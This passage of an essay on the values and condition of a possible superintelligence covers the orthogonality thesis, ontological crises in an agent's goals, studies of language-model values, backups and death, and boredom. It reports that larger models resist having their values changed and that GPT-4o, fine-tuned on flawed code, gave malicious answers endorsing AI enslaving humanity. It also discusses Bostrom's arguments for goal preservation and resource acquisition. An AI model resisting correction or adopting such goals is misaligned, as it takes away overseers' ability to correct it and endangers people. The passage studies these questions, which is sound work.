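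The line isn't arbitrary, because thinking about off switches affects how many games the program can expect to win, while thinking about human welfare mostly doesn't. But Häggström assumes that the program starts with a fixed final goal, and he admits that his reply is partly circular. If moral truths could move any sufficiently intelligent being, no such being could keep a goal like maximizing paperclips.

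Häggström lists three conditions for morality to have this power: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and any being that discovers them will act on them. If each condition had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Häggström doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out.

Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not value human life as we do. In a passage Häggström cites, Bostrom supposes that the morally right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to rearrange all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests that if people could still choose the system's values, they might keep the Milky Way for themselves and give up nearly all the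 other galaxies.

In *Golem XIV* (1981), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined an outcome that fits neither side of this debate. The American military builds a supercomputer, Golem, to plan its wars, but it loses interest in strategy and takes up philosophy. It lectures scientists on human nature and evolution, and eventually stops talking to them. A sister machine, Honest Annie, has no interest in people from the start. Golem's goals change when it reflects, as Müller and Cannon would expect, but its new goals have little to do with human welfare.

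Häggström mentions a related idea from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A superintelligence that revised its goals might end up with any of several stable ones, depending on the goals it started with. Its designers then couldn't freely choose its final goal, but they could try to start it near a good one. Lem's story is no evidence that reflection works like this, and Golem is no cleverer than Lem, who wrote its lectures. But the story describes, without contradiction, a mind that understands people, hasn't turned against them and has other interests.

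### When the words of a goal no longer fit

Even if designers give a system a goal stated in human terms and the system keeps it, the goal may stop making sense as the system learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an agent's ontology as its model of what exists. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the things its goal refers to may be missing from it. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent meant to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined.

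De Blanc proposes translating between the two ontologies. His program looks for the matching of old and new states that best preserves the agent's predictions. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The program matches each old end with the corresponding new end, and the new middle position about equally with each of the two old inner positions. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would hope.

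A goal about a position inside the corridor would be harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, de Blanc's matching would give full value to the fourth of the five positions and about half to the third. The agent would move to the fourth, although the goal might have been to stand third from the left.

The goal "keep people alive" can be read in different ways in a world where people can copy minds. In the table's example, a woman called Ada has her brain scanned, and a computer can run the scan as a conscious mind or store it as a file. The table shows how many people are alive on three readings of the goal. The second reading counts every running copy separately, while the third counts Ada and a copy as one mind until they diverge.

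| Situation | Living bodies | Running minds | Minds that still exist somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada before the scan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada and a thousand running copies | 1 | 1,001 | 1 |
| One running copy, after Ada's body dies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a stored file | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before anyone could copy minds, all three readings gave the same answer, so the system could not have learned from its training which one we meant. If it counted bodies, it could delete a thousand frightened copies of Ada without breaking any rule. If it tried to maximize the number of running minds, it might fill its computers with copies of whichever person took the least computing power to run. If it counted minds that still existed somewhere, it could store everyone's mind and let their bodies die.

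De Blanc's method can't be used to choose between the readings, because they predict the same events but differ on which facts matter. People faced a smaller crisis of this kind when ventilators made it possible to keep a person's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Before then, the heart, breathing and brain had all stopped within minutes of each other. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. No measurement could have settled the matter, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide.

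De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases. A superintelligence that cared about us would need to know how we extend our words to new situations, but we don't yet agree on how they apply to Ada.

### What do language models value?

The orthogonality thesis covers all possible minds, including ones nobody is likely to build. If the first superintelligence developed from a language model, it would have learned from human writing, and this might give it something like human values.

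In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as though they ranked all the outcomes on a single scale, and they also agreed more with each other. But some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than in others. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as we would expect from Häggström's argument.

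These results depend on how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values shifted considerably with small changes in format. A model's forced choice between two groups of lives may therefore reflect the format of the question as much as the model's values.

Another approach is to observe the values that models express in use. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined about 300,000 conversations in which its model Claude had to make a value judgement, and listed 3,307 values. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Claude usually went along with the user's values and strongly resisted them in only 3 per cent of the conversations. The most common values are recognizably human, but we would expect Claude to express them because Anthropic trained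 it to be a polite assistant.

Such values can change easily. In work that appeared in 2025 and then in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious. It could still write code and hold a conversation, so a little extra training had changed its apparent values much more than its abilities, roughly as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

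Yet the model talked like a film villain rather than adopting a goal such as counting sand. Researchers at OpenAI later traced much of this behaviour to a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when a model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The values that language models readily adopt may therefore span a much narrower range than Bostrom considers, closer to the range found in human writing, which includes plenty of cruelty.

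Models might not keep the values they learn from human text. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for results that a computer can check, and a reward for solving a problem doesn't depend on what people care about. AlphaZero, which was trained with rewards alone, learned nothing about human welfare. We don't know how much of the values learned from text would survive many generations of such training, particularly if AI systems designed it.

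### Death for a being with backups

Even a superintelligence that shared none of our values might have reasons to avoid death. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal for the future will want to be around to pursue it, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Hutter expected easy copying to lower the value placed on life. Losing one copy might matter little to a being that could copy itself. If another copy with the same goal carried on, only the work since the last backup would be lost.

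Bostrom suggests that keeping its goal would be a large part of what survival means for such a being. This reverses some of our intuitions. The being might regard the destruction of its computer as a nuisance if a backup remained, but if someone retrained every copy to want something else, nothing would be left that pursued its old goal. Bostrom also imagines a population of programs that swap memories, skills and personalities so freely that he compares it to a soup. Goals might then be easier to follow over time than individuals.

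Backups wouldn't make the being immortal. Suppose it keeps five copies in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction every year, and replaces any it loses at the end of the year. The chance that separate accidents destroy all five in the same year is one in ten billion. But a war, a computer virus or an order from its owners might destroy them all at once. If the yearly chance of this is one in ten thousand, the being would last about ten thousand years on average, and more copies of the same kind would hardly help.

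For a being with no expected lifespan, death would be a risk to manage rather than a certainty. People plan much of their lives around that certainty. They choose careers, have children and write wills knowing roughly how long they have. The being could understand why a dying man wants to make peace with his brother, but it would face no similar deadline.

### Would it get bored?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people need death to save them from boredom. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses a character in a play by Karel Čapek. When she was 42, her father gave her an elixir that stopped her from ageing. She is now 342, and everything leaves her bored and cold. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

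Williams presents a dilemma about Elina Makropulos, which Fischer sets out clearly in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), the Polish version of a 1994 essay. If her character stays the same, everything that could mean something to a woman like her will eventually have happened. If it changes, it isn't clear why she should now want the life her later self will lead.

Fischer thinks Williams asks too much of an endless life. Williams looks for one activity that could absorb a person forever, but an immortal could mix friendship, music, study and sport, as mortals do. We also consider a mortal life worth living even if it includes long stretches of boredom, and Fischer sees no reason to hold an endless life to a higher standard. Some pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney to overcome a fear of heights may be delighted and never want to climb another mountain. Other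 pleasures, such as good food and music, are repeatable. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses that Fischer's argument requires people to space these pleasures out.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes other replies to Williams. Some desires, such as a scientist's desire to understand the universe, might never run out. An immortal might also forget having satisfied a desire and so could satisfy it again. People can't forget at will, but a software mind could delete its memory of a novel each year and reread it as if it were new.

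Fischer notes that Williams's claim must be limited to creatures like us, since otherwise it would imply that God is bored. The claim need not hold for an AI either. A system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would never run out of digits, and it would have as much reason to find the ten-trillionth as the tenth. We would find such an existence unbearable only because we get bored.

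Boredom is useful, though, because it makes people and animals stop doing things that no longer bring anything new. Engineers have built something similar into learning programs by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Some of these programs get stuck in front of a screen of random static, because static is always unfamiliar. A superintelligence with many goals would also need some way to tell when to move on, but it could do this without finding anything tedious.

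### Conditions that any finite agent would keep

A machine would have a limited supply of energy, matter and computing power, even though it doesn't get hungry. Bostrom argues that extra resources would help with almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32. An agent that wanted to be certain would never have enough, whereas a person who has eaten a good meal stops being hungry. Copying would make scarcity worse, because a thousand copies sharing a fixed stock of chips would each have only a thousandth of the computing power.

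Dependence would change more. Today's AI systems rely on people for chips and electricity. A system that ran its own factories and power stations would no longer need us, but it might need the cooperation of other powerful agents, if there were any. Bostrom suggests that an agent might openly give itself the new final goal of keeping its promises, so that others could trust it. Trust and reputation could therefore matter to a being that felt no affection, though a superintelligence with no rivals would have little use for either. No superintelligence would have begun life as a baby dependent on others, unless it started as a copy of a human mind.

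Like us, a superintelligence would also have to act before it knew how things would turn out. It couldn't predict the weather a year ahead, see what was happening on a distant star until the light arrived, or foresee exactly what a more capable successor would do.

Such a being would still have to make choices, though not always the same ones humans face. A student who can't decide between medicine and music has to give one of them up, at least for a while. A mind that could copy itself could study both, but it would have to choose how to divide its computing power between them. Copying itself also wouldn't let it both dam a river and leave it wild, because all the copies would share one river.

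Nagel's essay *The Absurd* (1971) describes another condition that a superintelligence might share. He argues that our lives are absurd because we take our aims seriously and yet can always step back and see them as arbitrary or open to doubt. A mouse can't step back in this way, so its life isn't absurd. Nagel rejects the idea that life is absurd because it is short, since a life that is absurd at seventy years might be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever.

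A superintelligence could presumably step back from its goals as far as we can from ours. It might see that it counts sand only because a programmer once gave it that goal, much as parents can see that they love their children partly because evolution favoured parents who did. Nagel observes that people who step back in this way generally go on living as before. This supports Häggström against Müller and Cannon, since the machine might go on counting sand just as the parents go on loving their children.
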